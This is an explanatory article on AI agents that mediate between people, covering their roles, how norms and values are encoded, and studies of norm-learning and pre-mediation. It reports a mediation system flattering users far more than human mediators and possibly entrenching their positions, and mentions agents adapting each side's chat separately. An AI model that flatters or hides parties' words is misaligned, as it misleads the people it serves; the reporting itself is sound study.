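# AI agents that mediate communication between people: how they handle norms, values and intentions, and what they risk

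## Where an AI agent can sit between people

A mediating agent is an AI system that stands between two or more people and changes, adds to or produces the communication between them. Mild cases have existed for years. Gmail suggests short replies to emails, and Google Translate lets people who share no language converse. Newer systems go further. Some rewrite a hostile message before the other person reads it. Others propose terms to the two sides of a dispute, draft a statement that a divided group might accept, or bargain for someone who is absent. Such systems may help people who would otherwise quarrel or give up. They can also subtly change what people say and what they then agree to, so much depends on how they handle the norms, values and intentions of the people involved.

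### The definition and its gap

Research on AI-mediated communication grew out of the study of computer-mediated communication, meaning email, texting, social networks and video calls. Scholars in that field assumed that a person created the message and the technology carried it. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) dropped that assumption in *AI-Mediated Communication* and gave the definition that most later work cites. They define AI-mediated communication as communication between people in which a software agent acts "on behalf of a communicator" by changing, adding to or writing messages to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal.

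Systems that fit the definition differ in magnitude, which is how much the agent changes, from correcting a spelling to writing an entirely new message. They also differ in autonomy, which is how far the agent works without the sender's supervision. Autonomy ranges from suggesting three replies, where the sender picks one and keeps nearly all the control, to chatting for the sender on a dating site, where the sender keeps very little. Hancock and colleagues also distinguish systems by medium (text, audio or video), by the impression they aim for (trustworthy, funny, dominant) and by whether they work for the sender or the receiver.

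The definition deliberately excludes talking to Siri or Alexa, because those assistants represent no other person, and the ranking of a news feed, which supports communication only indirectly. *IMAGINE* (2022) objects that the definition covers the making of messages and neglects their reception. That objection seems only partly fair, since Hancock and colleagues do mention tools for receivers, such as one that estimates whether a sender is lying. However, such a tool hardly changes, adds to or writes a message.

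The words "on behalf of a communicator" leave a more serious gap. A program that takes input from both sides of a dispute and suggests a settlement represents neither side, so on a strict reading its work is not AI-mediated communication. Later writers have mostly broadened the term to cover such programs. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) applies it wherever AI systems take part in producing or transforming human messages, a definition broad enough to include a neutral party.

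### One message, four positions

Suppose someone sells a used camera online. A week after delivery, the buyer reports a scratched lens and asks for a full refund. The seller types, "You scratched it yourself and now you want a free camera. I know your type. Not a cent." What happens next depends on where the agent sits between them.

| Position of the agent | What it does with the message | Who reads the original | Whom it serves |
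|---|---|---|---|
| Editor of one person's messages | Offers the seller a new version: "The lens had no scratch when I packed it, so I won't refund the price." | The seller; the buyer too, if the seller rejects the new version | The seller |
| Third-party mediator | Asks the seller about the state of the lens and the buyer about the use of the camera, then suggests terms, such as sharing a repair bill | Both sides in a shared chat; only the seller if the message went to the mediator in private | Both sides equally |
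| Facilitator of a group | Meets the message in a forum where traders are debating a common rule on returns; restates the issue (who pays for damage that nobody can date?) and invites quieter members to speak | Everyone in the forum | The group, which makes its own decision |
| Delegate | Treats the message as an instruction from the seller, its principal, and negotiates with the buyer directly | The seller | The seller |

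In every row the agent handles the original too, and so, potentially, does the company that runs it.

Whether the editor is the most modest of the four depends on its autonomy. A seller who approves each new version of a message is still its author. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025), by contrast, describes a pair of agents that adapts the chat for each user, so the two people no longer share one conversation. With such a design, the buyer might never learn how angry the seller was, and the seller might never realize this.

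A delegate and a third-party mediator can both ask a buyer, "Would you accept half the repair cost?" The buyer has reason to read this as a suggestion to both sides if it comes from a mediator, but as the other side's offer, perhaps an opening one, if it comes from a delegate. Hancock and colleagues compare the delegate's situation to the principal–agent relationship in economics, where one party hands some authority to another and then has to worry about how it is used. In *Habermolt* (2026), which deals with AI representatives in group deliberation, people write their own input, an agent acts for them in their absence, and they can afterwards inspect and correct what it said in their name. Without that check, a camera seller could discover that the agent had already promised a refund.

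The line between mediator and facilitator is less clear. *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?* (Weisswange, Javed and colleagues, 2023) uses 25 videos of group situations to identify six roles for a robot, including facilitating discussions and resolving conflicts. Groups in discussion often already had a shared goal and needed help with balance and focus, whereas many interventions in conflicts only interrupted the fight. A forum debate on returns can turn from a discussion into a conflict.

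Other classifications use different criteria. Sundar and Lee's scheme, which *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) applies to newer agents, sorts them by whether the AI is a communicator or a mediator and whether the audience is one person or many. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) looks at how the content travels, for example whether people relay an AI's text or the AI reformulates theirs. The advantage of sorting by allegiance is that it tells buyers whose interests the agent serves, which is their most pressing question.

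One system can also move between positions. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) argues that any such change of role must be explicit. The students in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) liked the idea of an AI that could switch roles but doubted that every role was compatible with neutrality. The camera case supports their doubt, because an editor that offers to mediate after an hour of polishing the seller's drafts has already heard one side in private.

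### Norms, values, intentions and context

A social norm is an informal rule about acceptable behaviour that members of a group expect each other to follow. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe others follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a widespread habit but not a norm in this sense, because people don't do it on account of what their neighbours expect. Software that learns from records of past conversations therefore cannot establish whether it is acceptable for sellers to insult buyers just by counting how often they do.

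What norms make appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden also depends on the person and the situation. Norms govern small matters as well as serious ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions both promise-breaking and how loudly to talk.

A value is something that a person or group considers important, such as fairness, honesty or privacy. Norms may serve values, but different norms can serve the same value. Two trading communities may both value respect, but one may show it through formal address and the other through plain speaking. Some norms, such as discriminatory ones, serve no value worth having. An agent that enforces the local norm therefore does not always serve what the people concerned care about.

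A speaker's intention is what they are trying to bring about by saying something. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) sorts utterances into five kinds, using a classification from the philosophy of language. Two of them matter most for the camera dispute. An assertive, such as "You scratched it yourself", describes the world and can be true or false. A directive is meant to get the listener to do something. The words alone often don't show which kind an utterance is. If the seller writes "Do you still have the box?", that might be a plain question, a request to send the camera back or a hint that the buyer is lying. Listeners use the common ground, the information that both parties take for granted, to decide which is meant.

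Social context is everything around a message that affects how people interpret it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) divides it into the situation, the roles and identities of the people involved, and their culture. *ZenGen* (2026) adds timing and what is at stake.

The same message can be appropriate or inappropriate depending only on who says it to whom. In *Your spouse needs professional help*, Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge whether messages were appropriate across 49 kinds of relationship. "Pull your car over!" is fine from a police officer but out of place from a complete stranger. A grandparent can say "You're so grown up now!" to a grandchild, but an employee shouldn't say it to a boss. Close friends can jokingly call each other stupid.

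Politeness theory gives a reason for this. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, people in conversation manage each other's *face*, the public self-image that everyone tries to maintain, which includes a wish to be liked and a wish not to be hindered. An order conflicts with the second wish. The driver accepts it from the police because their role carries authority, but takes it as an affront from a stranger, who has none. Cultures also differ in how much directness they tolerate, so the same refusal can be businesslike in one country and insulting in another. Even "I know your type" could be banter if the buyer and seller were old friends, and an editor that deleted it would have misread them.

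Before the current systems existed, Gil and Selman (2019) wrote in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* that AI systems must incorporate the norms, values and context of human interaction. One of their examples was the question "what are you doing?", which calls for a different answer when an employer asks it than when a co-worker does. They hoped that within ten years AI systems would reason effectively about conflicting social norms. The assistants of 2019 were far from this goal because they mostly matched a user's request to a short list of intentions that their builders had written in advance, and they could barely converse with two people at once.

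### Language models and prompts

Large language models (LLMs) removed the need for the list. An LLM is a program trained on a vast body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or fragment of a word and adding it to the text. Developers also train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Because an LLM can take in and produce almost any text, nobody has to foresee what the seller might want to say.

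A prompt is the text the model receives and responds to. It usually contains the designer's instructions, the conversation so far and any background the designer supplies, such as the marketplace's rules. In one set-up, Jurgens and colleagues used a prompt to ask the model whether a message was inappropriate in a given social setting. The prompt included a description of the relationship, the quoted message and an instruction to answer yes or no. Without the description of the relationship, the model would have had to guess from the message alone.

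The same LLM can fill any of the four positions. It acts as an editor if instructed to keep the refusal and drop the insults, or as a delegate if instructed to act for the seller and offer no more than 30 dollars. Its position also depends on the rest of the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, the engine, from an AI system, which joins one or more models to other components such as a user interface or a content filter. The other components route the messages, so they determine who can read the original.

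### What human mediators work with

Much of the thinking about agents in disputes comes from human negotiation, where "position" has a different meaning. *Principled Negotiation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, uses it for a fixed demand, as opposed to an interest, which is the need or concern behind the demand. The classic example comes from *Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton, and LitCharts' guide to the book retells it. Two men in a library quarrel over a window. One wants it open for fresh air and the other wants it shut to avoid a draught, so the librarian opens a window in the next room.

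Their interests could both be met, even though their positions could not. In the camera dispute, the buyer demands a full refund and the seller refuses to pay anything. The buyer's interest may be having a working lens before a wedding on Saturday, and the seller's may be keeping a clean rating on the site. A quick repair at shared cost, with no bad review, could satisfy both, but an agent that considered only the demands would probably propose refunding half the price.

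Human mediators also work under rules about their own conduct. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution include three principles that recur in discussions of AI mediators:

- Self-determination: the parties reach a voluntary decision, through free and informed choices about both the process and the outcome.
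- Impartiality: the mediator acts without favouritism, bias or prejudice.
- Confidentiality: the mediator keeps what the parties disclose to itself, and passes on nothing from a private session without the consent of the person who disclosed it.

An editor or a delegate serves one person by design, so impartiality makes no sense for it, but self-determination still applies. If an editor softens a seller's "Not a cent" into "I'd rather not", the buyer may take it as an invitation to haggle, and the agent will have reopened a question the seller had already settled.

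### The parts of a mediating agent

Whatever its position, an agent needs a representation of the setting's norms, whether as written rules, examples or patterns the model learned in training. It also needs to interpret what each person in the conversation means and wants, and how they relate to each other. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) sorts the necessary information into content, culture and people, and argues that an agent cannot fully understand the content without the other two.

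The agent also needs a rule for when to speak. An editor can step in just before a message is sent, but a mediator or facilitator has to decide when to intervene, and staying silent may be better. In some of the videos that Weisswange and colleagues studied, the human mediator let the conflict continue, kept bystanders out of it and discussed it with the group afterwards.

Finally, the agent needs something to say. For the camera seller, that could be a rewritten sentence, a question about the packing or a proposal to split the repair bill.

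## How norms and values are represented

The norms of a place determine whether an agent should soften a remark like "I know your type" or leave it alone, so the agent needs those norms in a usable form. Designers can write them as formal rules, train a model on dialogues in which people have marked violations, state them in the prompt, or let the agent infer them from how a group reacts to its members.

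### Formal rules

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs act on their own and affect each other, wrote norms as rules long before LLMs existed. An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission leaves the choice to the agent. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), an obligation has a precondition that triggers it, a postcondition that fulfills it and a time limit, as in "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps." In the same paper, a prohibition rules out some effect at all times.

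Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, also record who owes the duty to whom and attach a sanction to violations. Such a rule for a third-party mediator in the camera dispute might look like this.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Obligation |
| Subject (who must act) | The mediating agent |
| Object (whom the duty serves) | The buyer and the seller |
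| Antecedent (when the rule applies) | One party makes an offer |
| Consequent (what must happen) | The other party receives the message within 10 minutes |
| Sanction | The marketplace refunds its mediation fee |

Because every part is explicit, a simple program can read the log and establish whether the agent complied. The trouble starts with the second rule. Suppose the marketplace also wants the agent to hold back insults for an hour, so that angry people can reconsider. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use a small rule language, SLEEC, which takes its name from the five kinds of norm in their title. In that language the two rules would read:

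```
M1  when OfferReceived then ForwardMessage within 10 minutes
M2  when InsultDetected then not ForwardMessage within 60 minutes
    unless senderInsists
```

Now the seller writes, "I know your type. I'll put 20 dollars towards the repair and that's it." The message contains an offer and an insult. M1 requires the agent to forward it within ten minutes and M2 forbids forwarding it for an hour, so the agent has to break one of them unless the seller insists. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes this type of conflict, in which an obligation and a prohibition cover the same action in overlapping periods.

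Some conflicts between norms have a natural solution. In an example from *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook, and now she says, "Help me cook these vegetables." Most people would treat the new request as an exception and still not help her cook at other times. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) turns such intuitions into theorems about the order and scope of norms. For instance, a later, narrower obligation adds an exception to an earlier prohibition, while a later, broader prohibition cancels an earlier obligation.

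Scope doesn't help with M1 and M2, because neither rule is narrower than the other. Offers often come without insults, and insults without offers. Somebody has to decide which rule matters more and then change the other, which is how *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) describes conflict resolution in general. One possible change is this:

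```
M1'  when OfferReceived then ForwardMessage within 10 minutes
     unless (containsInsult and (not senderInsists)) then ForwardTermsOnly
```

The buyer now gets the offer of 20 dollars without the remark about types. But the agent now has to be able to separate the offer's terms from abuse.

Calinescu and colleagues put this sort of repair into a five-stage process. Developers first list what the agent can perceive and do. They then work out rules with lawyers, ethicists, users and others, and check those rules for faults. Finally, they build the agent and verify that it complies. To turn a principle into a rule, they look for a proxy that the agent can observe. For a robot that assists people with mild impairments at home, the proxy for human autonomy is whether the user agrees to a call for help.

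Under one set of rules, a robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if the person doesn't assent, it must not call for four minutes. If a fire breaks out just after someone has fallen and declined help, the robot can't obey both the smoke alarm rule and the ban on calling. Software that works through the possible sequences of events finds this conflict, and shortening the ban to one minute removes it. A second tool, which examines all the rules together and compares them with the robot's purpose, finds a more serious problem. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would never call for help. The developers have to limit the ban to people who respond, and give the robot a way to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether the person answers.

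The last stage tests the design. In one version, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it dealt with a fall, and the verification tool found a sequence of events in which the call came too late. If the developers can't get past a stage, they cancel the agent, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good outcome.

Checks like these would catch the clash between M1 and M2 before any trader ran into it. But they can't establish whether "InsultDetected" fires at the right moments, which is most of the difficulty in a conversation. If the buyer and seller are old friends, a consistent set of rules will still hold back their jokes. Rules also cover only what somebody foresaw. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trade-off between explicit rules, which are precise but rigid, and social norms, which cover more situations and which people adapt as they go.

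### Labelled dialogues

Designers can collect examples and let a model generalise from them instead of defining an insult. *RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 9,258 dialogues about Chinese social norms, sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Fifteen trained people wrote 512 of the dialogues, and ChatGPT generated the rest. Each dialogue started from a scenario, such as two classmates discussing the bill in a restaurant, that specified the place, relationship, topic and relevant norms.

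The norms fall into seven categories: apology, criticism, greeting, persuasion, request, thanking and leave-taking. Each category has a rule in ordinary language. Under the rule for criticism, people commonly criticise subordinates directly but approach superiors much more indirectly. In the example, the speaker mentions to a minister what "seems to be a typo". Under the rule for leave-taking, the person who leaves should begin with an apology or a reason.

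Zhan and colleagues defined four tasks, in the order in which an agent would need them:

- Detect: decide which category an utterance belongs to and whether it follows or breaks the rule.
- Estimate the impact: rate a violation as high-impact if it is likely to cause serious consequences, such as bad feeling or damage to the relationship, and otherwise as low-impact.
- Remediate: rewrite the utterance so that it fits the norm, or advise the speaker when new wording won't be enough, for example because they should accept an invitation that they have refused.
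- Justify: explain which norm the speaker broke and why the remedy works.

In the restaurant scenario, one classmate pays for the other's meal and leaves, saying "Remember to pay me back later." In the reference solution, the speaker instead apologises for leaving early and adds, "It's my treat." The justification given is that friends in China often cover each other's small expenses. This version fits the norm, but the speaker gives up being repaid. One of the models that Zhan and colleagues trained kept the request and turned it into a joke ("don't forget to pay me back, haha"), which may be closer to what the speaker wanted.

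For the main human evaluation, the researchers took 100 norm-breaking utterances from the human-written dialogues and had ChatGPT write a remedy and a justification for each. Six annotators judged that the remedy resolved the violation in 96% of the human cases and 87% of ChatGPT's. They judged that the justification correctly explained the violation in 95% of the human cases and 90% of ChatGPT's, and the remedy in 88% and 82%. In a second evaluation, annotators scored four fine-tuned Chinese models from 1 to 3. The best model averaged 2.33 for the effectiveness of its remedies, and the worst, which produced long and irrelevant text, averaged 1.37.

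Detection went less well. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 45.9 out of 100 at choosing the category, measured by F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, scored 51.8 after training on about 300 human-written dialogues, 39.6 after training on the synthetic ones alone and 60.6 with both. Thousands of synthetic dialogues were therefore less effective than a few hundred human-written ones, but adding them improved the score. All these models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current LLM could detect.

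The figures on human agreement are less dated. Two extra reviewers checked the labels, and Zhan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.55 for the norm category, 0.68 for whether a violation had occurred and 0.59 for its impact. Of the 1,012 reviewed dialogues, 28% remained in dispute until the chief annotator decided. These people knew Chinese culture and had written rules to follow, so two strangers in a trading dispute would probably disagree more often. A better model can't remove this problem, because a perfect score on the disputed dialogues would only mean that it matched the chief annotator's decisions.

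### Norms in the prompt

With an LLM, a designer can write a norm in the prompt, such as "Address buyers formally and never comment on their character", and change it later. This works fairly well. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a grid world with errands to run, such as ordering in a café and then leaving. The community there has an arbitrary norm, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should have. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its errands without a violation in 90.7% of the test episodes when the prompt stated the norm, and in 44.0% when it had to discover the norm itself. A conventional planning program with the norm built in scored 100%, so the model's 9-point shortfall when told the norm comes from errors in applying it.

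The wording of a norm also matters. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) compares "You *should* brush your teeth", "You *must* return library books" and "You *have to* behave in class", which differ in their force, in the authority behind them and in the relationship they presuppose between speaker and listener. A marketplace that writes "sellers should stay polite" may intend a rule but get something more like a recommendation. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent about basic inferences, such as the one from "you must" to "you may", and had particular trouble with negation. Models have since improved in general, but it still seems wise to avoid prompts full of "must not, unless".

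Conflicts between norms are also easy to miss in ordinary language. If M1 and M2 appeared as two sentences in a prompt, no tool would detect the conflict, and the model might resolve it differently from one message to the next. People who write prompts, like people who write formal rules, can only include norms they know about, and many groups have never written theirs down.

### Norms learned from reactions

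Newcomers to a group usually learn its unwritten norms from how the members treat each other. Tzeng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reaction to a violation: a sanction, which is a punishment or reward; a "tell", which states what will happen to people who behave like that; and a hint, such as a cold look. In their simulation of a pandemic, healthy agents reacted in these ways to infected agents who went out. The agents learned by trial and error from numerical rewards, with a tell counting for 50% of a sanction and a hint for 30%. Societies with hints and tells established the norm of staying at home faster than those with sanctions alone. However, the simulated agents were always honest and knew how to interpret each other's signals, whereas in a real group chat a rebuke may be a joke.

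Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, tested whether LLMs notice a group's unstated norms. They put a model into a simulated chat with three or four other members, also LLMs, who followed a norm that nobody told the newcomer about. In one student chat, for example, members responded to bad exam results with dark one-liners, and sympathy was out of place. The newcomer could write, react to a message or stay silent, for up to eight turns. They instructed the other members to sanction it for breaking the norm. Six models each played 1,000 episodes.

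Claude Opus 4.7 backed down within three turns after 84.3% of sanctions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7%. The other four models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%. Models responded to direct criticism more often (80.4%) than to mockery (61.4%). Because backing down can consist of just an apology, Jacniacki and Bilski also tested whether a model that had seen more examples of the norm before its first mistake made fewer mistakes afterwards. Claude and Gemini did, though the relationship was modest (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). For the other four models the correlation was close to zero, so they showed no sign of having learned from the examples.

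*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested whether models could follow a local norm without a second chance. Each model read a finished group chat of about 27 turns, two or three of which demonstrated the norm, and then wrote a single reply. The norms included answering yes/no questions with only "yes" or "no", deflecting praise, and naming a concrete risk before agreeing to a plan. The researchers kept 38 scenarios in which an assistant's usual answer would break the norm. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which at least two of a model's three replies followed the norm, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that mentioned a possible "repeated local pattern or norm" without saying what it was.

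| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 23.7 | 23.7 |

A softer request to fit in with the group's tone and habits made no difference on average, but an explicit instruction to find similar earlier messages and imitate the responses brought scores close to the maximum. The models can evidently copy a pattern, but with an ordinary prompt they mostly don't apply it to their own responses.

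With so few scenarios, each score could easily be 15 points off. The judge was also a Gemini model, so it may have favored the Gemini model that came first, although rescoring with Claude Opus 4.8 didn't change the overall picture. Designers can easily tell an agent that the group may have its own norms and test whether this helps their chosen model, since Mistral's model did worse.

Newer models still struggle when the norm is truly unfamiliar. In NormGym, members who break the norm get a red cross visible to everyone, and the newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm. The best model, Claude Opus 5, then reached 55.3%, while the best human attempts at each norm averaged 88.0%. Li and colleagues found that the models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other people's, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that agents had to keep a certain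 distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this, but dropped the assumption only after it was penalised itself. In SCENE, by contrast, the two strongest models did benefit from examples, perhaps because chat norms are familiar enough from training that a few examples suffice to recognise them.

Models can also fail to tell a norm from a common habit, in Bicchieri's terms. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small model joined a debate among agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a secret norm, such as including a certain symbol. Individual members also had quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer, which could have a larger model edit its messages, copied the quirks along with the norm, and the set-ups that followed the norm best tended to copy the most quirks. Making imitation take up more of the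 message didn't help. With a limit of 200 words and a quirk such as opening with a sonnet, both accuracy and norm-following dropped steeply. Children in similar experiments copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

When an agent that handles other people's messages learns from its own mistakes, those mistakes go out under somebody else's name. For example, an editor may find out that a forum expects formal address only after forum members have snubbed the seller. SCENE and LoSoNA both mention another risk, which is that agents that learn norms well may also pick up cruelty in a group that rewards it.

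### Values as weights

When two norms conflict, a system can consider the values they serve. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe values as motives that come from within a person and norms as expectations people have of each other. They assume most people share the same broad values, such as security and care, but rank them differently. Software therefore typically represents a value as a weight or a rank, and a norm as a rule.

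Take M1 and M2 again. M1 serves candour, since the buyer learns quickly and exactly what the seller said, and M2 serves respect. An agent could score each possible action *a* by how well it serves each value, from −1 to +1, and add up the scores according to their weights:

U(*a*) = *w*(candour) × candour(*a*) + *w*(respect) × respect(*a*)

Suppose forwarding the whole message scores +1 for candour and −1 for respect, forwarding only the terms scores 0 and +1, and the two weights sum to 1. With a weight of 0.7 on candour, forwarding everything scores higher, 0.4 to 0.3. With 0.6, forwarding only the terms scores higher, 0.4 to 0.2. The decision flips at a weight of two-thirds, and the designer can't work out from either norm whether the weight should be above or below that. A strict ranking avoids the arithmetic, but then the top value always decides, even when the choice affects it only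 slightly and affects the other value a lot.

Simulated agents get such numbers from their programmers. In the pandemic simulation, reaching a goal counted as +1, breaking a norm as −0.5 and being sanctioned as −1. Leaving other effects aside, an infected agent that wanted to go shopping gained by going unless it expected a sanction. Real people's values are harder to obtain, because an agent often has to infer them from behaviour. Ajmeri and colleagues point out that no common framework yet connects such values with norms expressed as rules.

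It also matters whose weights the agent uses. An editor or a delegate can adopt those of the person it serves, but a third-party mediator works with two people whose weights differ, and any single set may favour one of them. Averaging over a community can similarly disadvantage minorities, such as a lung patient whose coworkers don't wear masks, an example from Ajmeri and colleagues. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that technical tools won't be enough and that the people concerned need procedures for negotiating an agreed order of values.

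A conflict between values and a norm can also be a reason to change the norm. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest treating repeated violations and complaints as a sign that a norm no longer fits, whereas a single violation may be noise. If sellers on the marketplace kept insisting that the agent forward their messages unchanged, M2 might be wrong for that community.

### Whose norms are on the list?

A common objection to using a single list of norms is that it imposes one culture on everybody. Norms from NormAd, a dataset organised by country, illustrate the problem. In Sudan, guests should arrive no more than ten minutes early or late, to respect the host's preparations. In Chile, people accept slight lateness at social gatherings but not at business meetings. An agent with only the Sudanese rule would criticise Chilean guests for lateness that their hosts accept.

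*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) used NormAd to measure how often LLMs break such norms in open conversation. It classifies a norm along six dimensions, including the culture, the situation, and whether the norm applies between people, between a person and an AI, or both. The last distinction is important for mediating agents because a message an agent writes for a seller has to satisfy the norms between people, but a question it asks in its own name may fall under different norms. People may expect more deference from an AI.

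For each norm, the researchers generated 40 prompts. One LLM picked out the norms relevant to a prompt, and a second judged whether the tested model's answer broke them. When the prompt didn't name a country, Gemini 2 Flash violated norms between people in 22% of cases, GPT-4o in 15% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. All three violated norms from Western countries such as the US, the UK and Sweden less often than those from China or South Korea. Naming the country lowered Gemini's rate to 16%, left GPT-4o's unchanged and raised Claude's to 7%, so this doesn't reliably help. These are older models, and human experts haven't yet validated the LLM judges. The absolute rates are less reliable than the pattern across countries, and even that pattern could partly reflect how accurately the judges apply each country's norms.

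The most direct reply to the objection is to write more lists. In *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) generated 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean, with 120 specific norms for each language. A third of the dialogues show how a speaker recovers from a violation, for example by apologising or explaining. Native speakers or cultural experts checked the norms, but an LLM drafted the Korean ones from survey answers about values and helped adapt the English and Chinese ones to match. Hong and colleagues say that "English" means American here, so a Londoner gets American norms, and everyone in Korea gets the same Korean ones regardless of age or region. Cheng and colleagues also use countries as a stand-in for cultures, though they note that smaller groups would fit their scheme too. Separate lists also don't cover conversations between cultures, such as an argument between a Korean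 seller and an American buyer.

Wynn and colleagues object to any fixed target, even a diverse one, because norms change too fast. They would rather have agents learn directly from each community. In principle, this would avoid imposing a culture, but their own results and those of NormGym show that agents can't yet learn norms this way reliably.

An agent without a written list of norms wouldn't be neutral either. In SCENE, models complied 99% of the time when a group preferred informal address and 64% of the time when it preferred formal address. They also did better in groups that liked long answers than in groups that liked short ones. So without instructions, a model tends to default to a casual, wordy style. Users can at least read a written list and object to it. If the list consists of separate rules that constrain the agent from outside, as in the process of Calinescu and colleagues,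 developers can also correct it without retraining the whole agent.

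## How the agent reads a conversation and decides when to speak

An agent with the right norms can still misjudge the people it deals with. When the camera seller writes "Not a cent", he may be refusing for good, or he may be taking an opening position and would gladly pay for half the repair to keep a clean rating. The agent has to work out which, usually from a few lines of text, and then decide whether to speak.

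### Preparing one party for a negotiation

The most direct way to find out what people want is to ask them in private. Human mediators do this in pre-mediation, a conversation with each party before everyone meets. The mediator learns what matters to the person, and the person can think about their priorities. Mediators often skip it. In a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, 34% had no substantive talks before the session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

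Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a system to hold these conversations. It uses GPT-4o in four separate roles:

1. A predictor reads the conversation so far and estimates 11 things about the user, such as which issues matter most to them, how they feel and whether they lean towards cooperating or competing. It attaches a confidence score to each estimate.
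2. A dialogue module uses the estimates to write the next reply. It works through eight phases: building rapport, exploring preferences, setting priorities, considering the other parties' views, dealing with emotions, confidence, relationships and closing.
3. A critic checks each reply before the user sees it, and either approves it or sends it back with a reason. It rejects replies that run over three sentences, for example, or contain more than one question.
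4. After the conversation, a summary module writes a report for the human mediator on the user's interests and feelings and on what the joint session should focus on.

Bergen and Kraus separated the critic from the writer because models that criticise their own output tend to reinforce their mistakes. They also prompted the dialogue module to ask questions rather than offer solutions, but it still gave some advice. For example, when one user worried that the others would think they were dodging chores, it suggested raising that worry openly.

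In Study 1, 38 students each played one of three roommates who disagreed about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the system for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. The system knew nothing about the other two roommates, who were fictional. It could therefore prepare all the parties to a dispute at the same time, but it can't spot trades that depend on what another party wants. The human mediator who reads the reports has to find those trades.

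The predictor was better than the professional mediators at inferring the students' preferences. By the end of the conversation, its root-mean-square error (roughly the size of a typical miss, with large misses counting extra) was 0.61, against 0.95 for the mediators. Afterwards, both groups of students trusted their mediator more than before and were more confident of a result that would suit everyone. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the other roommates.

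The system was also much more flattering. Something affirming appeared in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages, and users often commented that it was "too positive". This may have done some harm. The students rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. On average, the ratings rose by 0.20 among those who talked to the system and fell by 0.36 among those who talked to a person. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as entrenchment. A camera seller who hears several times that it's understandable to feel cheated may well be less willing to share a repair bill when the negotiation starts. The evidence for this is thin, though, because no negotiation followed, the system differed from the human mediators in many other ways, and a higher rating could also mean that someone now understands their own interests better.

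The critic did little to stop the flattery and rejected only 2.6% of replies. One encouraging sentence is harmless, and a critic that checks one message at a time doesn't detect that a third of them are encouraging. Bergen and Kraus recommend monitoring the whole session as well.

Study 2 used revised prompts. The dialogue module now had to limit affirmation, challenge vague answers and ask questions like "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" It also had to make users consider how likely the outcomes they hoped for were, and what they would do if those didn't happen. The critic was given stricter criteria and could now issue a warning, a verdict between approval and rejection. With 22 students, the share of affirming messages dropped to 16.8%, slightly below the human mediators' share in Study 1, and the critic rejected 22.2% of replies.

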